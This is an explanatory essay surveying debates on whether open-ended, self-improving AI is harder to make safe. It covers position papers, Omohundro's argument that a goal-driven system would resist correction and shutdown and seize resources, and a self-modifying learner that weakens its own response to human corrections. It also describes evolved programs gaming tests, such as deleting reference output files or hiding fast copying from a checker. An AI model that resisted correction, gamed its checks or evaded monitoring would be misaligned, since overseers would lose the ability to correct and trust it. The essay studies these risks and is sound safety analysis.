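# Are open-ended, continually self-improving AI systems harder to make safe than fixed models?

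## What "open-ended" means, and the dispute between Hughes and Sheth

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new things without a set end, as biological evolution and human technology do. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate the processes of living things in software, have tried for more than thirty years to write open-ended programs. Interest has since spread to mainstream AI research, partly because an open-ended program might invent better versions of itself. Companies now build self-improving systems, which change their own weights, code, tools or memory to perform better. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reported that the startup Recursive Superintelligence used its own automated research system on nearly every part of its first model.

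Developers usually test an AI model and then release it. If its weights, memory and surrounding code stay the same, it is a fixed model, and the test results describe the version people use. If the system keeps changing, the results describe an earlier version. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the system harder to make safe, and about why.

The disagreement is between two position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined open-endedness mathematically in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) and argued that no AI can surpass humans across the board without it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues adopted that definition in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) and argued that systems which meet it pose risks of their own. The International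 Conference on Machine Learning published the first paper in 2024 and accepted a revised version of the second in 2026, retitled *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

### Weights, objective, code and memory

Three parts of an AI system can stay fixed or change, and people arguing about "changing systems" often switch between them. The first is the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The second is the objective, the goal or score the system is built to maximise. The third is the code and memory around the model: the program that calls it, the tools it can use, and the notes and skills it stores.

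AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, trained by playing against copies of itself. Its weights changed constantly during training, but its objective, winning at Go, stayed the same. Hughes and colleagues still count it as open-ended. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, sets itself new tasks and saves each skill that works to a growing library, even though the weights of its language model stay fixed.

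*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes similar distinctions. It sorts the work by what improves (single outputs, the model's policy, the scaffolding around it, or the research process itself) and by who checks the improvement. It concludes that bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement differ in their supporting evidence and their risks.

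### Novelty and learnability

Both sides use a definition in which a system produces a sequence of artifacts. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as a design, a program, a theorem or a new version of an agent. An observer sees the first t artifacts and predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction was, and E stands for the average over random outcomes. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

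Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer gets better at predicting what comes next by continuing to watch, but once they stop, there will always be a later artifact that is harder for them to predict.

Two imaginary televisions, neither of them open-ended, show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows random static. Once an observer learns that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing more to learn, and the average loss stays flat. That television is learnable but soon stops being novel. The second keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch is a surprise, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so watching longer doesn't help the observer predict it. Air Street Press' *2025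 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) reports that Hughes, in a 2025 talk, contrasted the noisy television with AlphaGo's Move 37, which was new to Go players and also changed the theory of the game.

AlphaGo passes the test if its artifacts are the successive policies (ways of choosing moves) that it produced in training. People who study those policies play better against AlphaGo, so the policies are learnable. They also stay novel, because AlphaGo then finds further policies that beat even the people who studied the earlier ones. Neither condition depends on the program's objective, so a program with one fixed goal can keep surprising people in how it reaches that goal.

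Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A mouse would find a stream of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from it, a student of aerospace engineering would find it both novel and learnable, and a sufficiently knowledgeable alien would find nothing new. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, began to run out of novel behavior after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

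Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that foundation models, the large models trained on broad data on which developers build other systems, did not meet the test. A model trained on a fixed dataset resembles the television showing static. Since the model was able to learn the dataset, an observer able to model the same data would eventually stop being surprised by its output. Human users may not notice this because they forget. Someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order, for example, would keep finding new things until their memory filled up. Hughes and colleagues allowed two exceptions. The first is that developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions. The second is that a model might in principle recombine ideas endlessly from the text it receives while in use, provided something outside the model checks the results.

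Their argument about superhuman intelligence builds on this. Such an intelligence would by definition outdo every human at a wide range of tasks. Humans, individually and as societies, keep discovering new knowledge, so it must be able to do that too. A fixed dataset is unlikely to teach it how, because people seldom keep a clear record of how ideas develop and fail. It would have to gather its own evidence as it goes, as scientists do. Hughes and colleagues think nobody is likely to collect a sufficient dataset efficiently in advance, though they don't say that such a dataset is impossible.

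The argument's weak point is that open-endedness is defined relative to an observer. A machine far beyond human understanding would fail the learnability condition for humans, so it would be superhuman without being open-ended for them. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a superhuman system must be open-ended for some observer, possibly only itself, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

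### What follows for testing

To see how this bears on safety, suppose an observer who has studied the first t artifacts has a loss of ℓ(t, T) = T − t on artifact T. The system is novel because the loss rises with T, and learnable because the loss falls as t grows. An evaluator who certifies the system after 10 artifacts and stops watching has a loss of 40 on artifact 50 and 990 on artifact 1,000. A colleague who studies every artifact as it appears has a loss of 1 on both. A one-time test therefore loses its value as the system runs, but step-by-step review may remain useful.

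But the reviewer has to keep pace. A reviewer who reads only half of the artifacts has a loss of 25 when artifact 50 arrives and 500 when artifact 1,000 arrives. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a DeepMind program that evolves code, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. At one minute per iteration, one person would need about eight working years to read them all.

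The neat numbers also depend partly on the choice of function. ℓ(t, T) = T² − t² meets both conditions too, but under it even the diligent reviewer's loss grows, from 99 on artifact 50 to 199 on artifact 100. ℓ(t, T) = 1/t − 1/T also meets them, and under it the evaluator who left after artifact 10 never has a loss above 0.1, so leaving early makes little difference. Under the definition, old predictions get worse, but how fast and how far they do so has to be measured for any real system.

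How well people can predict a system's output doesn't determine whether the system is safe. An evaluator who correctly predicts that the next artifact will be the recipe for a dangerous virus has a loss near zero, while a system could keep surprising people forever with harmless chess problems.

### Hughes and colleagues on safety

In the DeepMind paper, Hughes and colleagues concede that open-endedness brings risks beyond those of existing foundation models. They write that developers should not aim to build systems which have these problems, and that solving them is a minimum specification. They first discuss the risks from systems that act. An open-ended system let out of its simulator may create things with harmful uses, or acquire a goal that fitted its training but not its designers' intent. It may also fall into specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without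 doing what the designers wanted. Hughes and colleagues regard open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, and hope that existing methods for safe exploration will apply to it.

Hughes and colleagues also worry that people cannot oversee a system if they cannot understand the artifacts it produces. They add that such a system would no longer be open-ended for humans, since humans could no longer learn from it, and so the work of keeping it understandable makes it both safe and useful. But it would stop being open-ended only by definition, and it could still keep producing artifacts. A developer who mainly wants those artifacts has much less reason to stop at that point than one who wants people to learn from them.

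Tim Rocktäschel, the paper's last author, went on to co-found Recursive. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he invokes the "information barrier", the writer Stanisław Lem's name for the point where knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. The company wants to break through that barrier by automating the scientific method. That aim is hard to reconcile with a safety case that needs human observers to keep learning.

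Learnability is weaker than understanding. The observer chooses which features to predict, just as a student reading research papers pays attention to the methods and ignores the font, and a danger may lie in a feature nobody chose. An open-ended system can also be superhuman and still have many weaknesses. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues mention that other researchers beat re-creations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

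Even if people understand an open-ended system, they still have to guide it. Hughes and colleagues say that such systems "often lack well-defined objectives that could be modified" and are unpredictable by design, though AlphaGo did have a well-defined objective. One option is to let human choices drive the search. They leave it as an unsolved problem how to direct a system towards any objective without ending its open-endedness. This problem matters for usefulness too, since a system exploring all of mathematics may end up pursuing obscure theorems. Society also has to adapt, by changing its rules quickly enough that harmful artifacts don't become entrenched and by guarding against feedback loops of the kind that cause flash crashes in financial markets.

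Even if all of this goes well, the parts may combine badly. Hughes and colleagues give the example of two systems that are each open-ended alone but stop being so when they interact. They suspect that some failures cannot be foreseen and that people can solve them only as they arise. They therefore want safety to be "anti-fragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder, so that each new failure leaves the joint system of people and machines safer.

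That can work for failures that people notice, survive and can trace to a cause. It doesn't help with a first failure that nobody can reverse, and a small unnoticed failure may spread to many later artifacts before anyone looks. Hughes and colleagues call for research into techniques for monitoring risks and coordinating a fast response, but they don't yet offer a working mechanism. In his 2025 talk, Hughes offered as a model the way societies raise children, who are also new intelligences, within education, institutions and norms. Air Street Press adds that the same approach to AI would need visibility, control and aligned incentives, none of which anyone can guarantee today. Children also develop slowly enough for their teachers to keep up, but people may not be able to keep up with AI.

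### The reply

Sheth and colleagues agree with Hughes and colleagues more than their papers' titles suggest. They use the same definition, and the DeepMind paper by Hughes and colleagues had already called for work on safety and open-endedness in tandem. They differ on timing. Hughes and colleagues expect to solve some problems only when they appear, while Sheth and colleagues want oversight, constraints and audits in place before deployment.

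They begin by defining safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when the artifacts are new, because a list of known errors cannot cover artifacts that nobody has imagined. The 2026 version also requires a system that is safe when tested to stay safe as its artifacts accumulate. A system can therefore be correctly certified as safe and later become unsafe.

The definition implies growing unpredictability. If a higher loss means that the observer gave an artifact a lower probability, then novelty guarantees that a less expected artifact will always eventually appear. (With the usual loss function, this holds for the average log-probability, not the average probability as the 2025 version says, but the error makes little difference to the argument.) Novelty and learnability alone do not imply that certification fails, as Sheth and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version.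 The example of endless harmless chess problems shows why. To conclude that an unpredictable system is unsafe, one must also assume that some of the unexpected artifacts are dangerous or that the system's goals change as it develops.

Sheth and colleagues rely most on a condition they added to the definition, that open-ended systems have no fixed objective. It comes first in their comparison with ordinary AI, and much of their argument about control depends on it. That argument builds on a tension between creativity and control that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described in 2020. The condition matters just as much to their argument about alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its designers or users want. They argue that without a reward function nobody has a basis for predicting where the search will go, and that earlier tests of a system's goals will become outdated as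 those goals evolve. But the definition they adopted does not require this condition, and AlphaGo satisfies it with an objective that never changed. These arguments therefore apply only to open-ended systems that choose their own goals.

Their example of misalignment is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that want sugar and use contraception. The analogy is awkward because the selection criterion stayed constant, and stray goals arising under a constant criterion are also a familiar worry about training with a fixed reward.

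Sheth and colleagues compare open-ended systems with "traditional" ones, a category that covers every other system, including agents that adapt continually. This puts an assistant that keeps learning after release, but never surprises its users in the way open-endedness requires, in the same category as a frozen model, even though the assistant's test results can go out of date.

Their claim about traceability has better support. They cite experiments showing that the results of searches that reward diversity are hard to reproduce, because small early differences cascade and nobody can recreate all the intermediate states. If that holds for larger systems, it undercuts the hope for anti-fragile safety, because people learn little from a failure whose cause they cannot find.

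Sheth and colleagues' boldest claim is that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle". In the 2025 version, they argued that improving two of these often compromises the third. In the 2026 version, they argue that it "necessarily degrades the third" and that the trade-off is structural. They offer no proof of this and no common scale for the three quantities. Their example is the OpenClaw agent ecosystem, which grew rapidly and in which an audit found vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that the trade-off was unavoidable. A better sandbox, for instance, could make a system safer without reducing its speed or novelty.

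A weaker version follows from limited review time. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can check 20 artifacts at two hours each, but only 10 if stranger artifacts take four hours each. If a system produces artifacts faster or makes them more novel, they get less scrutiny until someone adds reviewers or better tools. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives a sense of what a derivation would involve. It proves the conditions under which a gate that accepts or rejects each self-modification can keep total risk bounded while accepting improvements indefinitely.

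Some of the remedies Sheth and colleagues suggest directly address the testing problem. A "complexity budget" would cap how much each artifact may differ from the last, which would limit how much a new artifact could surprise a reviewer who is only one step behind. They also propose overseers that evolve alongside the system, which moves part of the difficulty to the overseer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) still lists reliable evaluation when system and evaluator change together as an open problem.

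Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that groups of open-ended agents will develop cooperation and regulate themselves. They reply that coordination in controlled settings is no evidence of reliable safety over long, loosely constrained runs. This is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the agents would be safe in such runs.

Others see open-ended search as a tool for safety. Clune, another co-founder of Recursive, argues this in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, though he concedes that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise their makers. He points to methods such as Rainbow Teaming, which generates varied hostile prompts to expose a model's weaknesses so that developers can patch them. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say it doesn't remove the need for safety analysis. The two positions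 are compatible, because developers can use open-ended search to test a fixed model without releasing the search system.

The sceptical view is that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or suppress what makes the systems valuable, and that too much caution will delay useful applications. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to constrain development broadly, and that finding risks early preserves the benefits and prevents clumsy regulation later. This answers the objection about delay, but not the objection that the constraints might fail. If they did, early analysis could warn a developer against deploying a system but could not make the system safe.

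## Theoretical arguments about fixed, absent and self-modified goals

Sheth and colleagues attribute much of the danger of open-ended systems to their lack of a fixed objective. In an older AI safety argument, the fixed objective itself is the danger. The best-known version comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them.

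### Goal preservation

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess and which can foresee the effects of its actions, including changes to its own software. The robot has a strong reason to improve its algorithm, because a better one would help it in every later game. But a change that subtly altered its goal would badly undermine its current one, because the robot would spend the rest of its existence working towards something else. It therefore has reason to study its own workings and make its goal explicit before changing anything, even if its designers left the goal implicit in the code.

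Omohundro uses economics to describe the form such a goal would take. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. A system that found such weaknesses in itself would have reason to remove them. The expected utility theorem implies that an agent without them behaves as if it maximises the average value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

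The chess robot judges every option by its current utility function. A future self with a different function would do worse by that standard, so the robot has reason to keep its function unchanged, which is called goal preservation. It also has reason to resist shutdown, because it can't play chess while it is off. And it has reason to acquire space, energy and matter, even if doing so harms others, because these resources help with almost any goal.

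Omohundro allows for a few unusual cases in which a system would change its own utility function. It might delete parts it never expects to use, to save storage. It might also make itself value revenge and tell its rivals, to deter them.

Goal preservation protects a mistaken goal just as well as a good one. Suppose the designers wanted the robot to teach people chess but programmed it to win as many games as possible. It expects to win 1,000 games next year, or 400 if the designers correct its goal, because it would then let its pupils win sometimes. Its current goal gives no value to the pupils' progress, so the correction would only mean 600 fewer wins. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, even if it understands exactly what the designers wanted. Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-modification would help, because a capable system that couldn't edit its own code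 could build another program to do the modified computation.

Omohundro's argument depends on what the goal covers and what the system can do. AlphaGo's objective concerned only positions on a board, and none of its moves could affect its off switch. The expected utility theorem doesn't remove this dependence, because it puts no limits on what a utility function may value. A robot that always shuts down on request also maximises a utility function, one that gives a high value to obeying. The argument is strongest for a system that plans far ahead and pursues results in the outside world. If such a system improves itself, its weights and code may change many times while a mistake in its original goal remains. If its designers got the goal right, the same tendency to preserve it would make the system safer.

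### Search without an objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two pioneers of open-ended search, criticise fixed objectives for a different reason. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that aiming directly at an ambitious objective is a poor way to achieve it, because the steps that lead to it seldom resemble it. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build computers. A planner in 1844 who funded only work that looked like progress towards a computer would not have funded the research that led to vacuum tubes.

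Lehman and Stanley had earlier demonstrated the problem with simulated robots in a maze where the direct routes to the exit were dead ends. A search that rewarded robots for finishing closer to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while one that ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new solved it in 39. However, a maze has far fewer places to explore than the enormous space of possible technologies. Stanley also accepts that objectives work well for modest aims, when the necessary steps are already in place.

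In a podcast debate with the host Liron Shapira, Stanley applied this view to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Like Hughes and colleagues, he thinks that a superintelligence must be open-ended, and he argued that people who picture it as a single-minded optimiser will prepare for the wrong risks. In his view, a superintelligence could not foresee what each invention would lead to, so it would have to experiment. It would also have many interests, and an extreme action in pursuit of one would sacrifice too much of the others. Shapira replied that the need for stepping stones reflects the limits of human foresight, and that a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped the vacuum tube. Stanley calls open-endedness a different kind of danger and doesn't claim that it makes AI safe. He tentatively suggests that humans should approve major decisions.

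Even if Stanley is right about how a superintelligence would think, part of Omohundro's argument still applies. A system cannot explore once someone has switched it off, and exploration takes energy, materials and computing power. Stanley gives the example of a superintelligence that wants half of the available resources for a giant particle accelerator, a decision he thinks should need human permission. Having many interests may limit how much a system uses for each one, but it can still need more resources in total than a system with a single interest.

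A system whose goals change freely has less reason to preserve its current ones. People might find such a system easier to redirect, but they could not count on it keeping good goals.

### Indirect incentives

Some systems fall between those with a fixed objective and those with none, and their designers influence the outcome only indirectly. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels of objectives and incentives. The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the search. The agent incentives are the drives that emerge in the agents the search produces, if those agents can learn.

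Like Sheth and colleagues, they use human evolution as an example, but they analyse it as if its ideal objective had been to create beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that aim. The agent incentives are human desires such as hunger, which now often misfire. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

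In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually close to the ideal objective. For example, an engineer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Someone who hopes to create intelligence through open-ended search can only guess which pressures will produce it. If the results are harmful, the engineer can adjust the reward and measure the effect, but the open-ended experimenter would have to predict how a new rule would affect many generations of interacting agents. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest that safety problems may be harder in open-ended search, though they acknowledge that it might have regularities that would make its results more predictable.

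The gap between what a system is rewarded for and what its designers want explains the control problem better than the absence of an objective does, because the size of that gap varies among open-ended systems. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning at Go, which was also what its designers wanted.

Ecoffet and colleagues nevertheless see some value in agents that outgrow their incentives. Reason evolved because it helped humans survive, but humans also used it to question their desires and to pursue love, justice and creativity. A society devoted entirely to reproduction would have eliminated these as inefficient. An AI that could recognise that its goal was trivial might be safer than one that turned the planet into paperclips because it had been told to make them. They concede that a highly intelligent AI could still have a meaningless goal, so it would not necessarily recognise the goal as trivial.

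The analogy with human evolution is also less comforting for AI developers. Humans approve of having outgrown evolution's incentives because they are the agents that did so. Developers would be in evolution's position, with agents that no longer pursued what the search had rewarded. Nothing in the example shows that those agents would move towards human values.

### Proofs before self-modification

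One way to control self-modification is to require a proof for every change. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out how such a system could operate. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program in which one part acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function u. It looks for new code together with a proof that

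u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code).

When the machine finds both a rewrite and the required proof, it switches to the new code, even if this replaces the proof searcher. Keeping the present code includes the option of searching further, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

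A Gödel Machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and it measures value by its utility function, u, rather than by human interests. In Schmidhuber's main example, u is the machine's expected total reward. If endlessly repeating one simple action brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and keep repeating the action. It may change u only if the new version is provably better according to the old one, which makes goal preservation a formal rule. A Gödel Machine with a mistaken utility function could therefore rewrite all its other code without ever finding a proof that justifies correcting the mistake. The later Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs with tests.

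Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, found a further obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013, and it arises when an agent must trust a successor that reasons as it does:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
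3. It cannot check the successor's decisions one by one, because the successor will think of things that it has not. It needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X.
5. If T provided the guarantee for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones.

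*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that, in general, a proof system can trust its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own, but that successor must choose a still weaker system for the next one, so reasoning power declines with each generation.

Later researchers found partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean placing part of its source code off limits. *ReSI* (2026) describes a related practical approach in which an automated loop improves a model's safety and a fixed gate checks each update. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard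 logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and constructs two that avoid the problem.

Another option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on this to prove that, under certain conditions, agents that choose what they would have wanted to commit to in advance never strictly prefer to modify themselves. They present their results as sketches, and one proof relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its properties, good or bad.

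A system that isn't defending a goal can also become impossible to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and can edit how strongly it responds to each. If corrections tend to lower its score, edits that weaken its response to them look like improvements. The learner may keep passing its behavioral tests while each correction changes it less. Ordinary neural networks can also lose their ability to learn, but a self-modifying agent can select the edits that cause the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing whether corrections still work after the agent has changed itself.

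Schmidhuber does not believe that self-improving AI threatens human survival, and he worries more about nuclear weapons. In interviews, he has argued that most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. He expects superintelligent machines to be interested mainly in one another, and to move into space, where most of the matter and energy is. He also expects them to be curious about life and to protect it, at least until they fully understand it.

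These reasons offer little lasting protection. Humans take little interest in ants but still build over their nests. Machines expanding into space would probably start with the materials and energy on Earth, because those are nearest. Schmidhuber concedes that curiosity would protect life only until the machines understood it. Scientists also sometimes harm what they study. Good intentions don't help if developers specify the wrong goal, and Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine would protect people only if doing so increased its utility.

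### How fast improvement might go

The speed of self-improvement determines how much time people have to correct such errors. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast it would be on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project might make a few deep discoveries, after which its AI would rapidly improve its own ability to improve and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought progress would come from many small innovations across an economy whose members trade with and copy one another, so no single system would get far ahead. Developers may have only one chance to get the goal right in Yudkowsky's scenario, whereas in Hanson's they can learn from failures in weaker systems, provided the whole economy doesn't grow too fast for them to keep up.

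Improvement could also be abrupt without being confined to one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a research process involving AI agents, humans and automated evaluators can improve recursively without any one AI rewriting itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied such a process at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, in an 11-week assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic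 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, effective labor must grow by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she roughly estimates that effective labor must grow tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

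In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the benchmarks favor tasks with automatically checkable answers, which developers also train models to do. Research requires other skills, and Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents given researchers' questions stuck with approaches that had clearly stopped working. This is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

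Even a doubling in the pace of progress matters for oversight, because a developer that reviews its models every six months would face twice as much progress between reviews. Models can also cross warning thresholds unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

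Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack a clear framework for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. At a workshop on the conditions for starting it, he found that participants imagined very different futures. Some pictured today's AI with much stronger hacking and mathematical abilities. Others pictured machines that build factories and space probes but still reason in ways people can follow, or machines whose concepts are beyond human understanding. Better cybersecurity would help in the first case but do little in the last, where asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog which country to move to. Conitzer doubts that automating alignment research solves this, because building the automated researcher would then be the last alignment work that humans do.

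Conitzer also models why two developers might start the process anyway. Each gains 1 from starting, and each process does expected damage r to both developers. If the damage adds up, starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. With r = 3/4, each has a reason to start, but if both do, each ends up with 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −1/2, compared with 0 if neither starts. With r = 3/2, neither has a reason to start.

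But the damage may not add up, for example if one such process would be just as disastrous as two. With r = 3/2, a developer who expects the other to start would then get −1/2 by starting too and −3/2 by holding back, so both may start. However, neither gains by starting if it trusts the other to hold back, so a credible agreement could be enough to stop both. With r = 3/4 and damage that adds up, each would still be tempted to break such an agreement.

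### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building powerful AI that doesn't pursue goals in the world. He and his colleagues described the design, Scientist AI, in a 2025 paper, and he founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop it. One part of the system generates theories that might explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two theories are equally probable, and one gives a 90% chance that a drug is toxic while the other gives 10%, the system should answer 50%.

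The system's job is to predict accurately, without favoring an answer for the effects it would have. It would have no preferred state of the world to defend, so it would lack the reasons Omohundro's chess robot has for resisting shutdown. Its weights could keep changing as it learned from new data while its objective stayed the same.

Scientists could use such a predictor to develop theories and plan experiments. Developers could also use it as a guardrail for an agent. The predictor would estimate the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail would block any action whose probability is above a set limit. For an agent that runs continually, the limit has to be very low. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, it will cause harm once a day on average.

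But a user can easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, having a program carry out that action, feeding back the result and asking again. The combined system then pursues a goal even though the model inside it does not. Preventing this requires controlling both the code around the model and who can use the model.

A developer that offers only predictions may also lose customers to developers that offer agents, because companies want systems that can finish work without a person directing each step. If Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman intelligence has to gather its own evidence, a predictor that relies on people to run its experiments may also learn more slowly than an agent that runs them itself. Developers can keep their agents if they use the predictor as a guardrail, but the predictor then has to recognise harm in whatever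 new things those agents produce.

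## Experiments with open-ended search and self-rewriting code

For decades, researchers have run programs that search for new designs. Many of these programs use digital evolution, in which a computer copies candidate designs with random changes and lets some of them reproduce. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the people running such searches. They chose the accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts show that such surprises can happen but not how often.

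### Digital evolution

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. His program favored those with the highest average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. It produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

Another experiment used GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. The score measured how closely a candidate repair's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and other candidates, although they were still broken.

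Charles Ofria worked with programs that copy themselves and compete to reproduce. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that were faster than their parents. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but this didn't catch every fast program. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some programs began to perform them only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

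Ofria's test removed the mutants whose speed it detected and left the rest, so fast mutants could survive without any program planning to deceive him. A safety test can have the same effect on a changing system if developers repeatedly discard the versions that fail and keep building on those that pass.

Lehman and colleagues describe, under eleven headings, cases in which a search defeated the experimenters' intentions or exploited a bug. Nine headings cover only searches toward a score or target that people had set. The tenth covers one search of that kind and one for variety. The eleventh covers Ofria's programs, which competed to reproduce without a set score. Most of these cases are therefore examples of specification gaming in general and don't show that open-ended search is especially prone to it.

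Removing the score doesn't guarantee good behavior either. In Tierra, a system that Thomas Ray built in 1990, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time without being scored. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened. But in the first run that didn't crash, parasites evolved that used their neighbors' code to copy themselves, and then other programs evolved that stole processor time from the parasites.

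### Choosing problems by regret

One way to steer an open-ended search is to control which problems it generates. Michael Dennis, a co-author of the DeepMind position paper, introduced unsupervised environment design with colleagues in 2020. In this method, a program generates training environments for an agent and favors those with the highest regret, the best achievable total reward minus the agent's own.

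Suppose an agent scores 9 out of a possible 10 in an easy maze and 2 out of a possible 8 in a harder one. A third maze has no way out, so the agent scores 0, which is the best possible score. Regret is the best possible score minus the agent's score, so the regrets are 1, 6 and 0. A generator that looks for the highest regret would choose the harder maze, while one that looks for the lowest score would choose the impossible maze, where the agent can learn nothing.

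The best achievable return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it by training a second agent. If the second agent also scores only 2 in the harder maze, the estimated regret is zero and the generator misses a useful problem.

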